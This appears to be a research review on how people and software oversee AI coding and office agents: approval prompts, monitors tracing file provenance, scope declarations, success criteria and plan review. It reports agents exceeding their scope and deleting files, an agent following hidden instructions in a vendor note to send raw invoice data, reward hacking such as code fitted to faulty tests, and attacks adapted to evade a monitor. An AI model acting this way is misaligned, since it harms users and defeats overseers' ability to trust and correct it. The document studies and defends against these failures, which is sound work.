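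### What the production data can show

In Anthropic's data from real use, introduced earlier, serious unrequested harm (a score of at least 7 out of 10) occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged, to use invented numbers, 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the reported percentages would mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto-mode sessions per 10,000. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions but have slightly more harmful sessions overall. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing the flagging rate in each mode.

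The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen their own mode. A fairer test would randomly assign similar users to each mode and count the harm in all their sessions. The current data suggests that auto mode is no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't suggest that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### Whether users can control an AI reviewer

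Even if an AI reviewer performs well on average, a user may want to know which actions it will allow. Michael and Roesner worry that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that they can neither understand nor control. Their main example is an email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking. The "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an AI reviewer decide instead of the user, and users could not turn this off without blocking the tool or revoking access to it.

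Michael and Roesner say this differs from Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch off. Codex's Auto-review was also optional, but when it was on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have it check web requests while personally approving every deletion.

They also surveyed 21 designs for letting users set an agent's permissions, mostly from academic research. The designs were generally meant to require little work from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them the same way every time, but none fully achieved all three. Rules that are easy to write in plain language tend to need an AI model to interpret them, while rules that ordinary software can enforce predictably take more effort to write.

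Auto mode is less opaque than the chatbot's hidden reviewer because users can read and change its rules, but they can't tell from a rule how a model will apply it to a particular command. One reasonable compromise is to have fixed rules block the actions that must never run and an AI model judge the many ambiguous actions that remain. Users would then have firm guarantees where mistakes do the most damage, without having to write a rule for every case.

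### How often to check during a long task

In a task with many similar steps, the reviewer also needs to know when to check. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a problem of saving time. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. A user who checks only at the end may have to search all ten steps for the first mistake, then wait while the agent repeats the work from that point. Checking every step avoids this but takes time even when nothing is wrong.

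Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to check, based on the agent's accuracy and the time needed to confirm, find and redo steps. They tested it with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents in tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from about 265 seconds with checking only at the end to about 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

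Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Checks during the task cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People who can make only a few checks should therefore make some of them early, before later steps build on a mistake.

This schedule minimises time rather than harm. An agent that is 99% accurate may need few checks to work quickly, but the remaining 1% could include an irreversible payment. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. They also assume that users recognise errors when they check, but participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials in their preliminary study.

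### When people review a smaller share of the work

Some organisations are already cutting back human review because agents produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer between early 2025 and April 2026.

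The number of pull requests for each reviewer also doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects, where the share of changes reviewed by people was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

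Despite the thinner review at the company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that people may not need to inspect every routine change. But He and colleagues caution that reversals are a crude measure, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Automated review also expanded, so the result doesn't show what would happen if human review disappeared and nothing replaced it.

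Most code changes are also easier to undo than a payment or a leaked password, so the finding provides little evidence about whether agents can safely make payments or handle passwords without human review. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may proceed without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

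## What a reviewer needs to see before approving

An attentive reviewer can read a whole request and still approve something harmful if the request leaves out important information. This happens easily with coding agents because their permission prompts usually show a command, and it may be hard to tell from the text what the command will do.

### Commands and their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known victim. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of the reports. Most of those involved automatic approval, but in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. These counts don't show how often such prompts mislead users.

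In one example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The permission prompt shows a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for both the old and the new word. The code only changes one word in one file, which the prompt could have stated in a short sentence. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code the file contains, even though the command looks routine.

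*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common way to delete a program's temporary files and rebuild it. What "clean" deletes depends on a settings file in the project. In one project it removes only the temporary files, while in another it removes the source code and the project's history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen, however carefully they read it.

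Users can investigate a request before they answer it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests asking which exact files or accounts a command touches, whether it is reversible and whether it could expose a password. On some prompts, a keyboard shortcut brings up an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. But many users check much less. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they skim requests, 31.8% said they check the named file, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. None of these habits would reveal the destructive version of "make clean".

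A harness can instead run the command reversibly and then show what changed. YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who collected the 290 reports, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command, and in 8 tasks it recognised the damage and reversed it. In the other three it took the damage for part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal. A user could still have rejected these changes, but the test used software to answer the prompts, so it doesn't show whether a person would have.

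Wu and colleagues measured more directly how much it helps to see a command's effects, although their approver was an AI model. They created 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. The table compares three versions of the same approver.

| Information given to the AI approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
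|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver couldn't see a command's effects, it prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the safe tasks too. Seeing predicted effects made it safer but no better at recognising harmless commands. Seeing observed effects nearly eliminated the needless refusals. The same logic applies to people, who can't reliably approve one request and refuse another if the two look identical. The results also suggest that an explanation written before a command runs helps a reviewer less than a record of what the command did.

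More information was not always better, however. When the approver saw only the command and its observed effects, without the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and the approver blocked no safe twins. The reviewer also needs to be able to interpret the evidence. With a weaker model as approver, adding the observed effects to the conversation cut needless refusals from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

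Trial runs are limited to actions the harness can undo. Wu and colleagues disabled outside network access during their trials because nobody can recall a message or password once sent. A malicious program might also detect the trial and delay its damage.

Even a plain description of an action's effect may not be enough. Every request in Yan's experiment included one, yet 12 of the 34 participants who judged each action let the assistant read recent bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do. Some may have decided they wanted the extra help. But a clearer description won't much help a reviewer who overlooks the difference between what an action does and what the task required.

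### Violations that no single request reveals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who has an agent reconcile supplier invoices and lets it send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

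A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the request and its arguments. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the request to earlier steps. The invoice request is a cumulative violation, so an approval prompt could describe the pending action perfectly and still omit the reason to refuse it.

A reviewer who opened report.csv might notice the raw rows. If the agent had instead taken a few figures from a confidential contract, opening the file wouldn't reveal it, because figures don't show where they came from. Checking the file would also be slow if it were hundreds of pages long.

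Automatic checks can miss the same violations. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the software that guards agents while they run typically judges each action without considering how earlier actions have changed the situation. The paper adds that guards designed for a single agent will miss violations that emerge from the interaction of several agents. People also have trouble following several agents. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were using.

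Giving the reviewer a complete history along with the request makes the evidence available, but the reviewer still has to find the one step that matters and connect it to the pending action, and many won't try. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Four approval screens compared

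The invoice example comes from a study that tested whether a better screen would help. The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each participant judged 12 requests from an agent working on email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were legitimate and six broke the user's restrictions, some individually and some cumulatively.

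The first screen showed a short description of the action, as a conventional prompt does. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of the agent's steps.

The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action. It quoted the restriction at the top and showed the file's history beside the pending transfer. A statement just above the buttons connected the history to the transfer. For the invoices, the statement read that the attachment had been built from raw rows and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. Reviewers could open the recorded steps behind the statement. The screen did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction. The details of the action came from the harness's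 records, not the agent's description. Any such screen protects the user only if the action that runs is the one the reviewer approved.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
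| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first screen and the third, unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 39 out of 120. The third screen added both the restriction and the log, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. The first two screens also put participants at a disadvantage by leaving out the restriction, since a real user who wrote "summary totals only" may well remember it.

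The step from the third screen to the fourth tests the researchers' main idea, because only the arrangement of the facts changes. Unsafe approvals fell again, from 39 to 29. But only 40 people used these two screens, and a single participant who approved everything would add six unsafe approvals to a group's total. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated a change of −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8, which includes a small increase. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, their model and data imply about a 90% chance that the new arrangement helps. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the arrangement works. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

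The evidence that the fourth screen saves time compared with the log is a little stronger. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen, and the interval, roughly 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero. They found the two screens about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the short description. Organising the evidence seems to have saved participants some of the work of piecing it together, but they still had to read it.

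The fourth screen didn't help with every kind of violation. In the longest tasks, which had 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with it, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. The groups are small and overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. A single sentence may also be too short to explain how information passed through several files, in which case a diagram might work better.

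### What the better screens cost in ordinary use

Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, while nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless, so the extra time and refusals matter much more in ordinary use. In the earlier example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. If the experimental rates carried over, reviewers who saw the fourth screen instead of the short description would catch one or two more dangerous requests. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and, at the median times, spend four to five more hours reading.

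The rates probably wouldn't carry over to settings where dangerous requests are rare. People who expect every second request to be malicious are likely to look for trouble, and they may refuse harmless requests because they expect to refuse something. Someone who sees one dangerous request in 200 will probably refuse fewer requests, both harmless and dangerous, particularly once approval fatigue sets in. The researchers expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend studies that vary how common violations are.

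An extra 17 seconds is reasonable for a payment or a message to an outsider, but makes little sense for every command that lists a folder's contents. A detailed screen is therefore most useful when the harness sends only a few consequential actions to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends making important actions easier to find instead of just showing more information. It also suggests that prompts state whether an action can be undone, and how.

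### How a monitor traces what a file was built from

The volunteers saw correct consequence statements. In real use, software has to work out where each file came from, and the same researchers built an automatic monitor to do this. It records the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. It uses these records to map which files the agent derived or copied from others, and who has access to them.

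The central rule is that a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it:

*history of the new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ history of input 2 ∪ …*

The symbol ∪ combines the histories, and ⊇ means that the new file's history contains at least all of them. When the agent writes report.csv from the raw rows, they become part of the file's history. If the agent then turns report.csv into a PDF under another name, the raw rows remain in the PDF's history. The rule assumes only that the agent might have copied every input.

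This caution can go too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up carrying every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. One remedy it discusses is to estimate how much information each output carries about each input. In the invoice task, the summary totals that the user wants to send also come from the raw rows, so a ban on everything derived from them would block the legitimate report too. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file and compare that with what the user allowed.

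Users may have little control over what such systems treat as sensitive. Michael and Roesner found that designs based on security labels often let users label their own request but not outside data or tools. A user of such a design might not be able to mark the supplier invoices as confidential.

Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if the records it needs are incomplete, "violation" if they are complete and the action would break the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Without a separate "unknown" verdict, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as either safe or a violation. Treating it as safe could let an attack pass because one step had gone unrecorded. If missing evidence counted as a violation, the monitor would flag the agent's actions without grounds, and its detection rate would look better than it was.

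### How well the monitor works

In tests at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor correctly reported 107 violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

Cumulative violations were harder for the monitor to detect, as they are for people. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its record of how files were related, it detected 48 of the 80. Without any memory of the accumulated effects of earlier steps, it detected only 16. This is strong evidence that checking each action separately will miss most cumulative violations. When the monitor wasn't given the user's restriction, it detected 30 of the 80 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a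 poor substitute for knowing what the user wanted.

In another test, two agents based on small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each carried out 120 tasks containing an attack. When every action was approved automatically, the agents executed violations in 52 and 58 of the tasks, respectively. When software blocked every action that the monitor judged a violation or unknown, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Blocking only slightly reduced how many of 120 harmless tasks each agent completed, from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen.

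No person reviewed anything in this test, so the whole reduction came from software. This suggests that a harness should block clear violations itself and leave the reviewer only the cases it cannot settle. The result may be optimistic because the same researchers designed the monitor and the attacks, which came from only 24 templates run repeatedly. A real attacker could keep adapting, but even a fixed set of attacks adapted to the monitor reduced the cumulative violations it detected from 69 to 60 of 80, and increased the tasks in which the first agent executed violations from 6 to 12 of 120.

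### When the records are incomplete

The monitor can trace only what the harness records, and real tools may not report everything they do. When the researchers withheld part of the records, the monitor detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations (63.8%). Blocking the unknown cases still limited executed violations to 8 of 120, but the share of harmless tasks that the first agent completed fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. Incomplete records therefore made the system less safe and less useful.

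The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a clear statement of what is missing. In the invoice task, the reviewer might be told that nobody can tell which data went into report.csv, and could then open the file or ask the agent to recreate it from the totals. This would allow some legitimate work that automatic blocking would stop. But the reviewer starts with the same gap in the evidence as the monitor, and approving on a guess removes the protection that blocking provided.

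A confident but wrong statement would be more dangerous, because it gives the reviewer no reason to investigate. If the monitor missed the link between report.csv and the raw rows, the screen could describe the transfer as an ordinary report sent to an approved auditor. Automation bias would then make the reviewer more likely to miss a problem they might have spotted in the plain log. Reviewers can check the statement against the recorded steps, but only if they open the links. The researchers call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures how many they catch.

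## Success criteria written before the work starts

Even a reviewer who sees exactly what an action will do needs a standard to judge it by. Without written requirements, the reviewer can only judge whether the result looks right, and an agent's work usually does. Success criteria give the reviewer specific things to check, such as whether every receipt appears in exactly one claim. The agent can check its work against the same criteria before handing it over, and a reviewer who wants to accept less has to depart from a written requirement.

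### From a vague request to a standard

An outcome criterion describes the finished result. An automated test is a program that checks part of that result and returns pass or fail. It is faster and more consistent than a person, but it covers only what its author thought to test. A scope declaration limits what the agent may access or change while working. An agent could meet every outcome criterion and still exceed its scope, for example by deleting an old claim to avoid a duplicate.

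Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks the agent to "sort out my receipts from Lisbon". The employee could write these outcome criteria instead:

1. Every receipt in the Lisbon folder appears in exactly one claim.
2. The amount in each claim matches the amount on its receipt.
3. Every hotel night above the nightly limit has a written reason.
4. The total equals the sum of the claims.

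The scope declaration could let the agent read the Lisbon folder and the expense policy and create claims for this trip, but forbid it to change earlier claims, edit bank details or send email. Software can test the first and last criteria completely. It can also check whether a reason is given for an expensive hotel night, but a person has to judge whether the reason is good.

These criteria would still miss some errors. For example, the hotel might charge €212 and later refund €60, leaving a bill and a refund slip in the folder. If the agent enters the slip as a €60 expense, each receipt still appears once, each amount matches, and the total adds up, but that total is €272 instead of €152, and the employee receives €120 too much. A criterion about refunds would catch this error, but someone would have to think of refunds when writing the criteria.

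### What happens when nobody states the scope

Agents can exceed a request even when no attacker has misled them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Claude Code deleted all five, though only two were rubbish. Two others belonged to the project, and the fifth looked like an outdated settings file but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

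In a pilot, the researchers wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one included a block of text stating the authorised scope. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, never went out of scope when the block was present but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when it was missing. With two other models, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

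The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose the pilot scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. When they also randomly varied the style of the request, the files and other features, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The harness often mattered more. In the main set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing.

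Stating the scope had a much larger effect in a later experiment, reported by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They used the 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks on which Ji and colleagues had tested auto mode. One task asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The researchers added one statement to each request to limit what the agent could do, for instance by restricting it to the user's own files for one component in the development environment.

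| Agent | Tasks with out-of-scope changes, original request | The same, scope stated | Correct final result, original request | The same, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 21% | 49% |

The statements also helped the AI checkers that approve or block these agents' actions. With the statements, the checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of the same recorded out-of-scope actions, compared with 67–92% without them, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. Without the statements, a stronger checker model did not reliably help. This is unsurprising, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. Some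 of the misses Ji and colleagues found may therefore reflect missing instructions more than poor judgement.

Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. A real user will forget something, and the experiment didn't test partial or mistaken statements. A stated scope also helps only if the reviewer can tell what an action affects. A command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show who owns the job. AI checkers that knew the scope approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see the output of earlier commands, and 4% when they could.

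### Constraints that agents read and still break

A longer list of instructions is much harder to follow. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks from real software projects, with constraints on how to do the work. An agent might have to change files in only one folder, reproduce a bug before fixing it, add a test, and report the commands it ran. Software checked the simpler constraints, and an AI model judged the rest from the code and the record of the agent's steps.

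The best of 19 combinations of model and harness was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a harness called Cline. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints but passed every item on only 19.0% of tasks. The gap is partly a matter of arithmetic. The tasks have about eight constraints each, and an agent that met each one independently 70.1% of the time would meet all eight on about 6% of tasks:

0.701⁸ ≈ 0.06

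The all-item score also counts a task as failed whether the agent broke an important interface or left one line out of its report. A task can even fail because the agent correctly sacrificed a minor constraint to a more important one. The score was 19.0%, but some of the other 81% of results may have been useful. Still, a user who writes eight conditions shouldn't assume that the agent has met them all.

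In tests of seven models, each run in two harnesses, agents met 66.6% of constraints on the scope of changes, 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. The difference may arise because an agent can often obey a scope constraint just by not changing things.

Even so, 66.6% is far below the perfect record in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their agents received one statement about permitted targets, whereas those in *ANCHOR* had to follow several kinds of instruction at once. The models also differed. Keeping the scope declaration short and separate from style preferences seems sensible, although neither study tested this. Where a breach would do serious damage, the harness should block access to anything outside the scope. At the least, someone should compare the changed files with those the task declared, as Abdo and Brom did in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026).

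### When a passed test replaces the review

Someone also has to check the result against the criteria, and a passed test can make that seem unnecessary. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used a coding agent to do six short tasks, such as adding up a customer's charges. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the supplied tests in two.

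Participants had a written brief with all the requirements. They were also warned in the instructions that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others.

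Most participants did check something, but often the wrong thing. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with the 71 defects:

- In 6 cases, they relied on the supplied tests alone.
- In 23 cases, their other checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
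- In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26.

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. So in about half of all cases, they never produced a result that could have exposed the defect, even though the brief contained the requirement that the defect violated.

Work can pass its tests without meeting the brief, but because a test result is quick and definite, reviewers can be tempted to treat a pass as proof that the brief is met. One participant ran the tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another looked for cases missing from the supplied example, tested labels that differed only in capital letters, and found the defect. Reviewers could do this systematically by noting which test covers each criterion and spending their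 time on the criteria that no test covers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, the 11 cases came from only six participants, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The defects also varied in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

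Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may account for some of this, but their checks also became better targeted. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but when they did, they were much more likely to recognise a defect.

### Satisfying the letter of a test

An agent may satisfy explicit criteria without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits the measure of success instead of achieving the goal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that noticed which settings the visible tests used and wrote its date calculations to fit them.

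*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how often agents do this. It used programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification or each other, so no correct solution can pass and any agent that passes has cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks (21.7%), each time by writing code to fit the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. The agents could not pass honestly, so these rates probably overstate how often they would cheat on ordinary tasks.

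Tests can also mislead when an honest solution exists. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 large programs, including databases and an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs.

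The researchers treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent may honestly try to build a database and fail to make its parts work together. Either way, the visible tests made the program look much better than it was.

Human reviewers found a similar gap. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the AI-written changes were poorly written, broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet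 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Removing the criteria wouldn't solve this problem, because the reviewer would then judge by appearance, and an agent can also make work look right without doing it properly. It is better to improve the criteria, and two of these studies suggest how. Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests. Its cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, and it still passed ordinary tasks as often as before. That sentence named the exact shortcut the model had been taking, so it may do little against others. Hidden tests like those in *SpecBench* don't require anyone to predict the shortcut. The employee could similarly check a few random claims against the paper receipts, without telling the agent which ones.

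OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written to confirm one particular code change can also be too strict for judging other solutions. So a reviewer who rejects everything that fails a test may reject good work.

### When people change their minds

Another objection is that people often don't know their criteria until they see results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people grading language model output and found that they had to grade some of it to work out the criteria they needed. The study calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". For example, two participants wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun, but after seeing some responses they decided it was enough if most were.

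*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a user's requirements as a set that grows during a conversation:

*I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T*

Here *I₀* contains the requirements the user starts with, *I_T* contains those at the end, and ⊆ means each set includes everything in the one before. A user may first ask for a poem with an animal in it, and later realise they want a haiku about a tabby cat. The formula covers adding detail but not relaxing a requirement, as the two graders did. Agent developers face the same difficulty. According to *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), testing an agent reveals requirements that no fixed specification anticipated.

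This is a good reason to treat the first draft as provisional, but a draft is still useful because it gives people something to test. In *iRULER* (2026), participants applied their own scoring criteria to real pieces of writing, which helped them find logical flaws and sharpen their descriptions. The employee could likewise have the agent prepare five claims first, including one with a refund. The refund error would then be easier to spot, and the employee could add the missing criterion before the agent processes the rest of the folder.

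*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who revise their criteria are improving them or just responding to the particular outputs in front of them. A reviewer of an agent has an extra reason to fit the criteria to the output, because relaxing a criterion is easier than sending finished work back. If the original criteria are in writing, the reviewer can at least see that the standard has changed, give a reason, and recheck earlier work against the new version.

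Scope declarations need a stricter rule than outcome criteria. An employee who sees the finished claims can still change the rule on hotel receipts and have the agent redo them, but if the agent has already deleted last year's claims, tightening the scope won't restore them. The agent should therefore get permission before doing anything outside the declared scope, even when the outcome criteria are still changing.

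## Approving a plan instead of each action

A plan describes how an agent intends to meet the success criteria. When a reviewer approves it before the agent changes anything, one decision covers many actions, so approval fatigue is less likely. The reviewer also sees how the steps fit together, and may notice a harmful combination that they would miss if they reviewed each request separately.

The drawback is that one mistaken approval can affect many actions. If the agent plans to enter every refund as an expense, an employee who approves the plan has only one chance to notice the error, instead of the several they would have if they approved each claim. Approving a plan therefore protects the employee only if they can recognise a bad plan and the agent follows the one they approve.

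### What a plan should contain

A list of steps leaves out what the agent will affect and how to tell whether a step worked. A more useful plan has at least five fields, filled in here for the Lisbon receipts.

| Field | Example | How it helps the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Read the receipts, draft the claims, compare them with the policy, submit them | Missing or needless steps stand out |
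| Resources touched | Read the Lisbon folder and expense policy; create claims for this trip | The reviewer can compare access with the scope declaration |
| Side effects | Each submission notifies the finance department and starts a payment | The reviewer learns which steps are hard to reverse |
| A check for each step | After drafting, every receipt appears in exactly one claim | An error can come to light before later steps build on it |
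| Conditions for stopping | An amount is illegible, or a hotel night exceeds the limit | The agent returns to the reviewer instead of guessing |

The stopping conditions matter because the employee approves the plan before anyone has gone through the receipts. If the agent then finds a hotel bill above the limit, it stops and lets the employee decide.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) present a plan format for coding agents that also lists the agent's assumptions. The agent has to name the file that supports each one. If no file does, it must either schedule a check or state what would go wrong if the assumption were false. The plan also lists what the agent could not inspect. A developer they interviewed explained why this matters by describing an agent that had proposed a design that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

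Stating assumptions in the plan could also expose the refund error from the earlier example. If the plan included the line "every slip in the folder records money spent", an employee who remembered the hotel's refund could correct that assumption before the agent drafted any claims.

Waypoint keeps technical details in sections that the reviewer can expand, and highlights unusual decisions along with the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with checks. Some name a command and its expected result. Others need a person's judgement, so the agent cannot mark those as passed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that some developers used similar methods without a special format. They wrote down what a feature should not do as well as what it should. Some also had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements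 to find gaps in it.

### Whether people read plans more critically

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because plans are longer, come up less often and obviously matter.

But plans may need changing more often than commands. Most commands are routine, whereas an agent can misread a vague request in many ways, and users may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add. Suppose that half of all plans and 3% of commands deserve rejection. Users who reject 39% of plans must then be approving at least 11 bad ones in every 100, while users who reject 3% of commands could be catching every bad one. If so, they would be reading commands more carefully than plans. Rejection rates also differ between systems. Felder and colleagues cite a coding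 system called HULA, where engineers approved 82% of the plans.

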